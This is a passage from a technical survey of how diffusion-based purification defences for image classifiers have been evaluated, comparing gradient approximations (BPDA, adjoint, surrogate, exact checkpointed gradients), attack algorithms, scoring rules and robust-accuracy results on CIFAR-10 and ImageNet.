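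Evaluators therefore used substitutes for the exact gradient.

### The identity as a backward pass

The cheapest substitute is BPDA, which treats the purifier's derivative as 1. That derivative is often far from 1. Nie and colleagues work out a one-dimensional case in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v. Their formula, extended to include the initial noising step, gives the share of a perturbation that survives purification:

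vᾱ / (1 − ᾱ + vᾱ)

After 100 steps, ᾱ is about 0.90. A perturbation keeps 90% of its size along a direction in which photographs vary a lot (v = 1), but only 8% along one in which they vary little (v = 0.01).

The sum of two neighbouring pixels varies a lot between photographs, while their difference varies little. Suppose these two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the classifier's loss has slope 1 along the sum and slope 5 along the difference. BPDA uses those slopes unchanged, which makes the pixel gradients proportional to 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 − 5 = −4, so a signed step raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Purification reduces the true slopes to 0.9 and 0.4, which makes the pixel gradients proportional to 1.3 and 0.5, so the correct step raises both pixels. The BPDA step changes only the difference, and the purifier removes most of that change, so the loss rises less than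 half as much as it would with the correct step.

DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. The clearest evidence that BPDA's substitute gradient weakens the attack comes from ADP, an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim measured 66.91% accuracy for ADP under BPDA and 33.48% with exact gradients.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues knew that BPDA might be too weak and looked for a better gradient that they could compute within memory limits. If the denoising steps are very small, the process approaches a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change with continuous random noise. The adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, from the purified image back to the noisy one. Solving this equation recomputes the intermediate images while updating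 the gradient, so the images don't need to be stored and memory use stays constant.

The adjoint gradient would be exact if the solver were exact, but the defence takes 100 finite steps, and solving the equation in reverse does not retrace them exactly. Suppose a denoising step shrinks a deviation by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9. The reverse step adds a tenth of 0.9 and arrives at 0.99 instead of 1. Reversing 100 such steps would recover only 37% of the original deviation. The adjoint method therefore differentiates the denoising network at images the defence never produced.

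The paper checks the adjoint gradient in two ways, neither of them strong. In the one-dimensional Gaussian case, the gradient approached the correct value as the step size shrank, but the denoiser there is a linear function, unlike a real denoising network. On the real defence, reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed robust accuracy, but accuracy would also be stable if the gradient were about equally unhelpful at both step sizes.

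### Fewer, larger steps

Lee and Kim returned to ordinary backpropagation but applied it to a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. For DiffPure, they computed gradients through 20 steps instead of 100 and tested the resulting images on the full defence. The gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximates that of the full defence, because larger steps produce somewhat different images and involve fewer random draws.

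They ran PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step at ε = 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a version of DiffPure that denoises deterministically in ten steps, for which the exact gradient does fit in memory.

| Purifier | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
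| DiffPure | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Deterministic version | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Deterministic version | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |
| Deterministic version | Exact | 10 | 35.96% |

The deterministic rows compare the adjoint and exact gradients using the same defence, attack and step size. The adjoint gradient overstates accuracy by more than 34 points, and since only the gradient differs, it is the cause of the error. On DiffPure itself, even a crude four-step surrogate gives a stronger attack than the adjoint method.

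For GDMP the fall was larger still, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with a surrogate. The results also reverse the original argument for guidance:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

BPDA gave the three versions nearly the same score. Attacks with better gradients showed that the version with the best clean accuracy had almost no robustness, presumably because guidance restores the perturbation along with the image content. Purification also weakened classifiers that were already robust. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% under attack on its own and 58.24% with a diffusion purifier, though Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped.

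Surrogate scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. As *ADBM* (2024) points out, the surrogate does not give the full gradient, and DiffPure's accuracy was still falling as the surrogate grew longer. The problem is worse for Lee and Kim's own defence, which purifies each image eight times with gradually increasing noise. They report 55.82% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10, the lowest figure from six surrogates, but the surrogate that produced this figure takes only seven denoising steps, while the defence takes 470. For DiffPure, a surrogate with a fifth of the defence's steps gave a clearly stronger attack than one with a twenty-fifth, so a surrogate with less than a sixtieth of the steps could easily miss many adversarial examples.

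### DiffAttack

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, dealt with memory by computing each step twice. Their procedure is as follows.

1. Run the full purifier and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, run it again from its stored input, and keep its internal values this time.
3. Carry the gradient back through that step, then free the memory.
4. Move to the step before and repeat.

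A hundred stored CIFAR-10 images take up about 1.2 megabytes, and memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. In principle, the stored image at each step is enough to recover the exact gradient, because the noise added at that step does not affect its derivative.

The approximation lies in what the attack tries to maximise. Kang and colleagues feared that a gradient passing through thousands of layers would vanish or explode, so they added a second loss at intermediate steps:

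L = L_cls + λ E[ w(t) d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

L_cls is the usual classification loss, w(t) is a weight, and λ balances the two parts. The second part measures the distance d between xₜ, the image at noise level t as noise is added, and x′ₜ, the image at the same level as noise is removed. Increasing this distance makes the purifier reconstruct the wrong image, and the gradient from an intermediate step passes through fewer layers. But a bad reconstruction of a cat may still look like a cat, so if λ is too large, the attack uses its budget to degrade the image instead of changing the label.

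| Dataset and classifier | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% |

The CIFAR-10 results are 24 and 26 points below the original claims, but the first is nearly the same as the 46.84% that Lee and Kim had reached with no extra loss. The comparison with the adjoint attack therefore doesn't show that the extra loss helps. Every accuracy reported for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests a test on as few as 128 images. That would give a margin of error of about nine points either way. The attack may also be weaker than it looked. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) rechecked its adversarial examples over repeated purifications in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks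 (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* and found an accuracy of 61.57%.

### Why AutoAttack overstated robustness

DiffPure's original score was high partly because the evaluation used the adjoint gradient and AutoAttack. Lee and Kim compared AutoAttack with PGD, giving both the same surrogate gradients and 20 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, and ADP's was 59.53% and 33.48%. PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack's component attacks for 100, which may account for some of the difference.

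A more likely cause is that AutoAttack can treat a single misclassification as success. Suppose a classifier behind a random purifier classifies a slightly perturbed image correctly nine times in ten. Over 100 attack steps it will almost certainly make at least one mistake, and the attack may keep the perturbation from that step. When the purifier is run again, that perturbation fails nine times in ten. Kang and colleagues avoid this by continuing to strengthen the perturbation after an image has been misclassified. A lucky draw can also disrupt APGD's step-size rule by setting a record loss that later, better images fail to beat. This seems to matter less, since Du and colleagues found APGD about as strong as PGD when they used exact gradients and kept the image with the highest loss.

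Gradient-free attacks were even weaker. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack, higher than under AutoAttack, and took this as direct evidence against gradient masking. That inference fails for the same reason as it did for deep Bayes, and the purifier's randomness also weakens Square Attack. Kang and colleagues measured 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 83.37% under SPSA, both more than 35 points higher than under DiffAttack.

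### The case for random purification

The designers reply that randomness makes attacks harder and doesn't just distort the measurement of robustness. The attacker has to choose a perturbation before the defence draws its noise, so the perturbation must work for most draws. As evidence, Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

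That 31-point gap depends on the adjoint gradient, which may have worked better on the deterministic version. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, the random purifier kept 46.84% and the deterministic one 35.96%, a gap of 11 points. The true gap may be smaller, because only the deterministic figure comes from exact gradients. In a separate test, Lee and Kim found that random denoising did better than deterministic denoising when the purifier started from 100 noise steps (44.77% against 37.15%), but slightly worse with 200 (50.43% against 51.29%).

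Randomness can raise a robustness score in two ways. Averaging over noise may make the classifier's typical answer change more slowly as the image changes, which is real robustness. Noise also makes each gradient less accurate, but this protects the classifier only until the attacker has enough compute to average over many draws. The compute needed can be large. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, timed the eight-round purifier of Lee and Kim at 47 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card. At that speed, the purifications alone would take about 52 hours per image for an attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step.

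Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that more noise helps mislead attackers who rely on the diffusion model's gradients, and their own purifier adds much more. The purifier needs only 29 denoising steps, which makes it practical to compute exact gradients. It kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. They measured this with AutoAttack, so the figure may be too high for the same reasons as DiffPure's.

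## Exact gradients and repeated sampling for diffusion purification (2024–2026)

Until the end of 2023, most attacks on DiffPure used approximate gradients, and most evaluators purified each attacked image only once. Later work used exact gradients and purified each image repeatedly. Exact gradients lowered the reported accuracy of most diffusion purifiers, but the size of the drop depends on how the evaluator scores a defence that can label the same image differently on different runs.

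### Recomputing the purifier one step at a time

Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure's 100 denoising steps needs too much memory. DiffAttack avoided this with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image between steps and recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. But Du and colleagues found that DiffAttack's code for DiffPure still took the gradient from the adjoint method. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gives a checkpointing procedure that computes the exact gradient. Besides the images, it stores the random noise zₜ from each step, so that the recomputed images match those from the forward pass. It then multiplies the gradient by √ᾱ, the factor by which the initial noising scaled the input.

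Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ, the image at step t. If one denoising step is xₜ₋₁ = D(xₜ, zₜ), the backward pass starts from g₀, at the purified image, and repeats

gₜ = [ ∂D(xₜ, zₜ) / ∂xₜ ]ᵀ gₜ₋₁

For a CIFAR-10 image, the derivative in brackets is a 3,072 × 3,072 table, but the software never has to construct the whole table. It multiplies each value of the recomputed xₜ₋₁ by the matching entry of gₜ₋₁, adds up the products, and differentiates the sum with respect to xₜ while treating gₜ₋₁ as a constant.

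For example, a one-pixel purifier might have two steps, each computing x²/4 + z, where z is noise. Starting from x₂ = 2, with noise of 0.2 and then 0.04, it gives x₁ = 1.2 and x₀ = 0.4. The slope of a step is x/2. If the loss has slope 5 at x₀, its slope is g₁ = 5 × 0.6 = 3 at x₁ and g₂ = 3 × 1 = 3 at x₂. The backward pass needs the stored values 1.2 and 2, and the intermediate results of only one step at a time.

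Checkpointing requires a second forward run. Du and colleagues tested a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing kept memory use constant but took about twice as long. Their exact-gradient attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image. On the same hardware, the adjoint method took 23 minutes, and a surrogate with fewer denoising steps took about four minutes.

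*ADBM* was among the first to attack diffusion purification by combining checkpointed gradients with many PGD steps and many random draws. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83% on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, compared with 51.13% using Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients. More steps or draws did not reduce accuracy further.

### Single draws, any failure and majority votes

Suppose an evaluator purifies one attacked image ten times, and the classifier labels eight of the purified images correctly and two incorrectly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *DiffHammer* to show how little a single test reveals. Three scoring rules each give a different result for the attacked image.

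| Rule | What counts as robust | Verdict on this image |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | One purification gives the right label | Robust with probability 80% |
| Any failure | All ten purifications give the right label | Broken |
| Majority vote | The most common label is right | Robust |

If each purification fails independently with probability p, an image survives M attempts with probability (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.2, it survives ten attempts only 11% of the time, but a majority vote over ten purifications misclassifies it less than 1% of the time.

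The single-draw rule matches DiffPure's intended use. Counting any failure as a successful attack is right if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, for instance to a login system or a spam filter. The majority-vote rule measures a different, slower defence, which purifies every image several times before returning a label.

The any-failure rule also penalises a purifier for mistakes it makes without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure labelled unmodified images correctly in 91% of purifications, but only 76.56% of the images were labelled correctly in all ten purifications. A low any-failure score should therefore be compared with clean accuracy under the same rule, but Kassis and colleagues report single-draw clean accuracy alongside it.

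Evaluators also differ over when to test. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Yiming Liu and colleagues finish the attack, purify the final image 20 times and count it as broken if any result is misclassified. DiffHammer and DiffBreak test about ten purifications at every step of the attack, so a 100-step attack can include up to 1,000 tests.

Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the attacker knows the random numbers the purifier will draw, so the purifier becomes a fixed function. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) report in *PurSAMERE* that random purifiers may lose most of their robust accuracy in this test. It measures how much of a defence's score depends on keeping its randomness secret, though few real attackers would know the random numbers.

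### Targeting purifications that share a weakness

EOT averages the gradients from several purifications. This can fail when the gradients disagree. Suppose six of ten purifications have a gradient of +1 for some pixel and the other four have a gradient of −1.5. The gradients sum to zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixel, even though raising its value might fool the classifier in six of the ten cases. Wang and colleagues call this a gradient dilemma. DiffHammer deals with it by concentrating on the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can defeat.

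1. Purify the current image ten times. For each result, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the purified image, which requires differentiating only the classifier.
2. Treat the losses as linear and look for one change that would raise as many of them as possible.
3. Give each purification a weight between 0 and 1 according to how likely that change is to fool the classifier.
4. Add up the weighted gradients and carry the total back through one representative purification.

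Step 4 replaces ten backward passes through the purifier with one, at the cost of some accuracy in the gradient.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 31.05% under PGD and 22.66% under DiffHammer, where a single failure across repeated runs counted against an image. The accuracy of GDMP, the guided purifier, was 36.91% and 27.54%. (DiffBreak's comparison table swaps the PGD figures for DiffPure and GDMP.) DiffHammer came close to its best result in about 20 steps. When it skipped the purifier in the backward pass, as BPDA does, DiffPure's accuracy rose by almost 13 points.

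### Faults in the gradient code

Storing the right images does not guarantee the right gradient. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier checkpointing code and found several faults.

- Too few noise samples. Most attacks averaged over 10 to 20 purifications, but on a test image the average gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.
- Mismatched time steps. A widely used equation solver rounds the time variable differently from ordinary code. If the recomputation ignores this, the denoising network receives slightly different times in the two passes, and the errors build up.
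- Randomness that the second run does not repeat. This matters little for DiffPure but can change the gradient of a guided purifier. Graphics-card software may also choose a different routine for the same calculation, though this altered the gradient by less than 0.01%.
- Missing guidance gradients. GDMP's guidance lets the input influence every step, but earlier code followed only the path through the initial noisy image. The guidance is itself a gradient, and differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software discards unless told otherwise.
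- Inconsistent step sizes. DiffHammer's code purified in steps of 0.01 but differentiated in steps of 0.02, using images stored from the smaller steps.

On one image, with DiffPure's full 100 steps, the time-step fault produced an error as large as the correct gradient. This does not support Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. Perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 1.41 times that length, and a difference of exactly that length means an angle of 60 degrees.

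It is harder to say how much these faults distorted published scores. With a single draw, Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% for DiffPure using checkpointing and AutoAttack, and Kassis and colleagues got 48.05%. But Kassis and colleagues also averaged over 128 purifications per step, far more than usual, which could account for part of the 14-point gap.

A rerun of Liu and colleagues' 20-purification test is more convincing because the rerun averaged over only ten purifications per step. Accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86% for DiffPure and from 40.97% to 10.55% for GDMP.

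The missing guidance gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input therefore affects the label only through the guidance, so code that omits the guidance gradients gives the attacker no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracy of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers. Kassis and colleagues restored the guidance gradients and purified each image 128 times. They measured 2.73% and 4.30% when one misclassified purification counted as a failure, and 25.78% and 27.73% when a majority vote decided the label.

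### Changing only the gradient

The main DiffBreak experiment attacked a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16, behind each purifier. It used AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with ten purifications for scoring.

| Purifier | Attack | Any failure | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer, corrected code | 10.16% | 38.28% |
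| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer, corrected code | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The first two rows differ only in the gradient. Replacing BPDA's identity function with the purifier's actual derivative reduced the number of images DiffPure classified correctly by majority vote from 185 to 101, a drop of 33 percentage points.

With n test images and a measured accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

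1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 39.45% on 256 images, the margin of error is 6.0 points either way, so the true figure for the whole test set could plausibly be between 33% and 45%. The 33-point fall is much larger than this margin. The one-point difference between exact gradients and DiffHammer in the majority-vote column is only three images.

Kassis and colleagues argue that exact gradients make DiffHammer's weighting unnecessary or even harmful. The majority-vote results support this, especially for GDMP. But DiffHammer looks for perturbations that defeat a group of purifications, which need not be a majority. Under the any-failure rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 7 points (18 images) lower against DiffHammer than against the plain attack. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, though Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to random variation. The weighting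 gave no such benefit on GDMP.

Exact gradients strengthen an attack less when they replace a good surrogate than when they replace BPDA. Surrogate gradients left DiffPure with 43.75% robust accuracy by majority vote, 4.3 points more than exact gradients did. Kassis and colleagues call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but the gap is 11 images, and whether it is statistically significant depends on how many images only the surrogate attack broke. Du and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points. Their surrogate test also had lower clean accuracy because it used a shorter denoising process.

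### Why 17% and 43% can both be right

MEFA, the May 2026 evaluation by Du and colleagues, also used exact gradients on DiffPure at ε = 8/255, but reported 42.75%. The attack saves its adversarial images, and a separate program then purifies each one 50 times and averages the classifier's outputs. The test used 510 images and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, which is smaller than DiffBreak's.

Most of the apparent conflict between the results comes from their different scoring rules. DiffBreak's 17.19% is the share of images classified correctly in all ten purifications at every step of the attack. MEFA's 42.75% is the share that the averaged classifier still labelled correctly after the attack.

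| Evaluation | Images | Single draw | Any failure | Vote or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADBM* | 512 | 45.83% | – | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | 48.05% | 17.19% (10 draws) | 39.45% (10 draws), 47.72% (128 draws) |
| Du and colleagues | 510 | 45.69% | – | 42.75% (50 draws) |

The single-draw figures agree within sampling error, and MEFA's averaged result lies between DiffBreak's two voting results. The choice of classifier may also account for a few points, since DiffPure scored 30.86% with the smaller classifier and 35.16% with the larger one in DiffBreak's rerun of the Liu test.

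DiffBreak's voting score probably rises with more draws for two reasons. A larger vote is a steadier defence, as Kassis and colleagues say. Their attacks also stop at the first success, which gives chance more influence when the vote is small. Suppose an image is misclassified in 30% of purifications at every step. A vote of ten has a 4.7% chance of misclassifying it, so over 100 steps this would happen at least once about 99% of the time. A vote of 128 would almost never misclassify it. Du and colleagues avoid this effect by purifying the saved images again, and they warn that counting the first failure overstates an attack's success.

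Repeated purification also makes results easier to reproduce. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50. Taking the answer that most purifications give for each image can raise or lower accuracy. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under L2 attacks with ε = 0.5, but lowered it slightly under L∞ attacks.

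The two evaluations also roughly agree on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. With the WideResNet-50-2 classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 29.69% in DiffBreak, using a majority vote over eight purifications, and 34% in MEFA. MEFA's figure comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points.

### An exact gradient that equals BPDA

Du and colleagues also attacked an older kind of purifier, built on an energy-based model. This model gives each image x an energy U(x), which is lower for more probable images. The purifier, which Mitch Hill and colleagues proposed in 2021, repeats the following step 1,500 times:

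xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + ηzₖ

Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise zₖ, and η sets the size of both changes. Hill, also an author of MEFA, had reported 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA. A retrained version of the model had only 6.08% accuracy under attack with exact gradients.

The activation function made the retraining necessary. Differentiating one step gives I − (η²/2)H, where I is the identity and H contains the second derivatives of U. The original network uses leaky ReLU, which is a straight line on either side of zero, so H is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of all 1,500 steps is then the identity, as BPDA assumes. As with the staircase classifier, the derivative misses the corners where the purifier's behaviour changes.

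Du and colleagues replaced leaky ReLU with a version that has a rounded corner, which gives H useful values. The retrained purifier scored 49.80% under BPDA, close to the 53.5% they measured for the original. The retrained purifier's fall to 6.08% therefore makes it likely that the original is weak too, but they did not break the original. An attacker could try using the smooth network in place of the original in the backward pass.

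### Does the attack steer the denoiser?

Kassis and colleagues say that a gradient attack on diffusion purification targets the denoiser itself and makes it generate adversarial images. They offer a theorem against the view, which defenders of the method often argue, that the denoiser returns images from the natural distribution whatever its input.

Their proof starts from the probability of a wrong label,

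Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x₀) p(path | x) d(path)

where a path is the full sequence of images from the noisy input to the purified output x₀. The classifier's term depends only on x₀, so changing x affects Q only through the probabilities of the different paths. The proof then rewrites the integral as an average over the random noise, whose gradient an attacker can estimate by backpropagating through sampled purifications. NES rests on a similar identity.

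The mathematics is sound if the functions are smooth, but it proves less than the theorem's wording suggests. The theorem describes the attack as modifying the denoiser's parameters, but the attack changes only the input and the weights stay fixed. The result also applies to any smooth, random preprocessing step. For example, it covers a purifier that shrinks every perturbation to a hundredth of its size and adds some noise, even though an attacker limited to 8 brightness levels could shift that purifier's output by only 0.08 levels. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can steer a purifier far enough to cause errors.

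The theorem refutes the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter that an attacker can't influence. The stronger claim, that the purified images themselves become adversarial, could be tested by running them through classifiers not used in the attack. If the denoiser had added features of the wrong class, those classifiers should often misclassify the images too.

### A low-frequency attack outside the norm limit

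Majority voting kept DiffPure at 47.72% with 128 purifications, so Kassis and colleagues tried a different kind of perturbation. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack uses gradient descent to adjust separate weights for each pixel, along with direct changes to the image.

For this result, the attack keeps the altered image within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original, with no ε limit. LPIPS compares the two images' features inside a neural network, and it tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. The attack's changes are smooth, which suits an attack on a denoiser because denoisers tend to preserve variation that neighbouring pixels share.

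Under majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, and GDMP's fell to less than 1% on both. The 47.72% remains the figure for an L∞ limit of 8/255. The same attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%, so these results don't show a weakness peculiar to purifiers. They are evidence that robustness within a norm limit may not carry over to other changes that people barely notice.

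### What majority voting preserves

Voting still provides real robustness against exact-gradient attacks that stay within the norm limit. In DiffBreak's attack with 128 purifications at each step, 17.58% of images survived even when a single misclassification counted as a success for the attack. The classifier therefore labelled each of those 45 images correctly thousands of times in a row.

The protection is slow and weaker than the best alternatives. Purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds on an A100 graphics card, and purifying 128 copies together took 26.5 seconds. The leading adversarially trained networks keep over 70% accuracy at the same limit with a single run. Combining the two approaches did not generally help. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy alone. Under the strongest attack, the combination averaged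 about 52% accuracy per purification, and about 35% when an image had to be classified correctly after all ten purifications.

### Compression as purification

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that some purifiers built from image compressors are hard to attack. A learned compressor discards detail, and its decoder fills the gaps. In a high-realism compressor, the decoder generates plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, so that its outputs resemble natural photographs. The compressors they tested are deterministic and fast. One, CRDR, processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took over an hour.

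Under attacks with ten PGD steps at ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, CRDR kept about 36% accuracy at its high-realism setting and 16% at its low-realism setting. Attacks with exact gradients were more effective than those using BPDA with the identity or a trained stand-in network, and Räber and colleagues concluded that gradient masking did not explain the robustness. Their longer attacks, run on 5,000 images, weaken that conclusion.

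| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Running the attack for longer removes almost half of the apparent robustness at 4/255. The remaining robustness at 400 steps is still more than twice the low-realism figure, although part of that gap reflects the difference in clean accuracy (62% versus 46%). Realism therefore seems to help, but the ten-step results overstate how much. CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all 11 adversarially trained models that Räber and colleagues placed behind it.

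An exact gradient can be useless to an attacker, as it was with Hyperprior, another compressor in the same tests. Accuracy with Hyperprior was 78.92% under 400 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, and almost the same when random noise replaced the compressor's gradient. Räber and colleagues then trained an ordinary network to imitate Hyperprior and used it for the backward pass, as in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

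### Evaluations of purifiers in 2026

Testing practice still varies. Nguyen and colleagues could use exact gradients for NADD, while Du and colleagues had only a BPDA result for the original energy-based purifier.

Hoang and colleagues remove the randomness instead. Their method, PurSAMERE, searches near the input for an image that the diffusion model can reconstruct well after small amounts of noise, favouring images whose neighbours also reconstruct well. They fix the noise samples in advance and assume that the attacker knows them, so every run gives the same answer and the attacker doesn't need EOT.

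A deterministic purifier's score under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, like any other attack result, unless the attack finds the worst permitted perturbation for every image. Only in that case would Hoang and colleagues be right that testing with known randomness gives a reliable lower bound. PurSAMERE's search is also an optimisation loop, like Defense-GAN's, so an attacker who wants its exact gradient has to differentiate through every step.

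## Diffusion models used directly as classifiers (2023–2026)

Diffusion purifiers pass the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) attribute much of DiffPure's weakness to that classifier. When they attacked DiffPure, the purified image kept enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier, although it had not turned into an image of another class. They therefore dropped the classifier and took the label from the diffusion model, much as ABS took it from ten autoencoders.

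### The lowest denoising error wins

In a class-conditional diffusion model, the denoising network receives a class y as an extra input. Given a noisy photograph of a cat, it should predict the noise more accurately when y is "cat" than when y is "truck". To classify an image x, the method adds known noise ε, runs the network once for each class, and averages the error over noise levels t and random draws of ε:

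d_y(x) = E[ wₜ ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ]

Here wₜ is a weight for each noise level. Apart from a small constant, −d_y(x) is a lower bound on log p(x|y). If all classes are equally common, using this bound in place of the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(−d_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ(x))

Take an image of two pixels, a single noise level with a weight of 1, and added noise of (1, −1):

| Class | Predicted noise | Squared error | Probability |
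|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, −0.9) | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 51% |
| Dog | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 36% |
| Truck | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 | 13% |

The classifier answers "cat". To change the answer to "dog", an attacker must close a gap of 0.36 between two errors.

Chen and colleagues assume that the lower bound equals the log-likelihood, but it is enough to assume that the gap between the two is the same for every class, because it then cancels out.

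They also showed that a perfect diffusion model would favour the class whose known images lie closest to the input. This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its known images included the test images with their correct labels. A change of 8 brightness levels moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in L2 distance, so an attacked image would nearly always stay closest to its own original. The result is therefore little evidence of robustness on new photographs.

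A real diffusion classifier had an accuracy of 93.55% on clean images and 35.94% under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Under the same attack, the best earlier generative classifier in the comparison had an accuracy of 8.20%, and an adversarially trained network had 70.90%.

### Raising the likelihood first

On attacked images, the trained model's denoising errors were much larger than a perfect model's. Chen and colleagues therefore added a step that moves the image towards ones the model finds more likely. The correct class is unknown at this point, so the step uses the denoising error without a class:

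min over x̂ of E[ wₜ ‖ε_θ(x̂ₜ, t) − ε‖² ], with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

It takes five gradient steps with momentum, each using one random noise level and one draw of noise. The diffusion classifier then labels x̂. They call the combination the robust diffusion classifier, or RDC. (The printed update divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries. Five such steps would move each pixel value by about an eighth of a brightness level on average, far too little to undo an attack, so the code presumably scales the step differently.)

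Classification with ten classes and about 1,000 noise levels needs some 10,000 network runs per image. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that one run predicts the noise for all ten classes. Ordinary diffusion training of this network gave only 60% accuracy, because its predictions for different classes were almost identical. Training it to classify gave 82.48% clean accuracy but no robustness. They finally trained it to copy the original model's predictions for every class.

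The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the time per image on one RTX 3090 graphics card. "One level" means each likelihood step samples a single noise level, and "all levels" means it averages over all of them.

| Classifier | Likelihood step | Seconds | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | None | 9.76 | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Ordinary network | All levels | 2.50 | 95.04% | 2.34% | 12.5% |
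| Ordinary network | One level | 0.10 | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion | All levels | 12.26 | 93.16% | 73.24% | 80.27% |
| Diffusion | One level | 9.86 | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% |
| Diffusion, all classes in one run | One level | 1.43 | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

The last row is the version in the paper's headline. The faster network lowers robustness by 4.4 points at the L∞ limit, although Chen and colleagues say it leaves robustness intact.

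*ADBM* reports that RDC needs several hundred times as many network runs as its own purifier. The difference in time may be much smaller, because RDC can process many noise levels at once, while a purifier must take its steps in order. In the same tests, DiffPure's 101 runs took 0.60 seconds, almost half as long as RDC's roughly 1,000 runs.

### How the attacks computed their gradients

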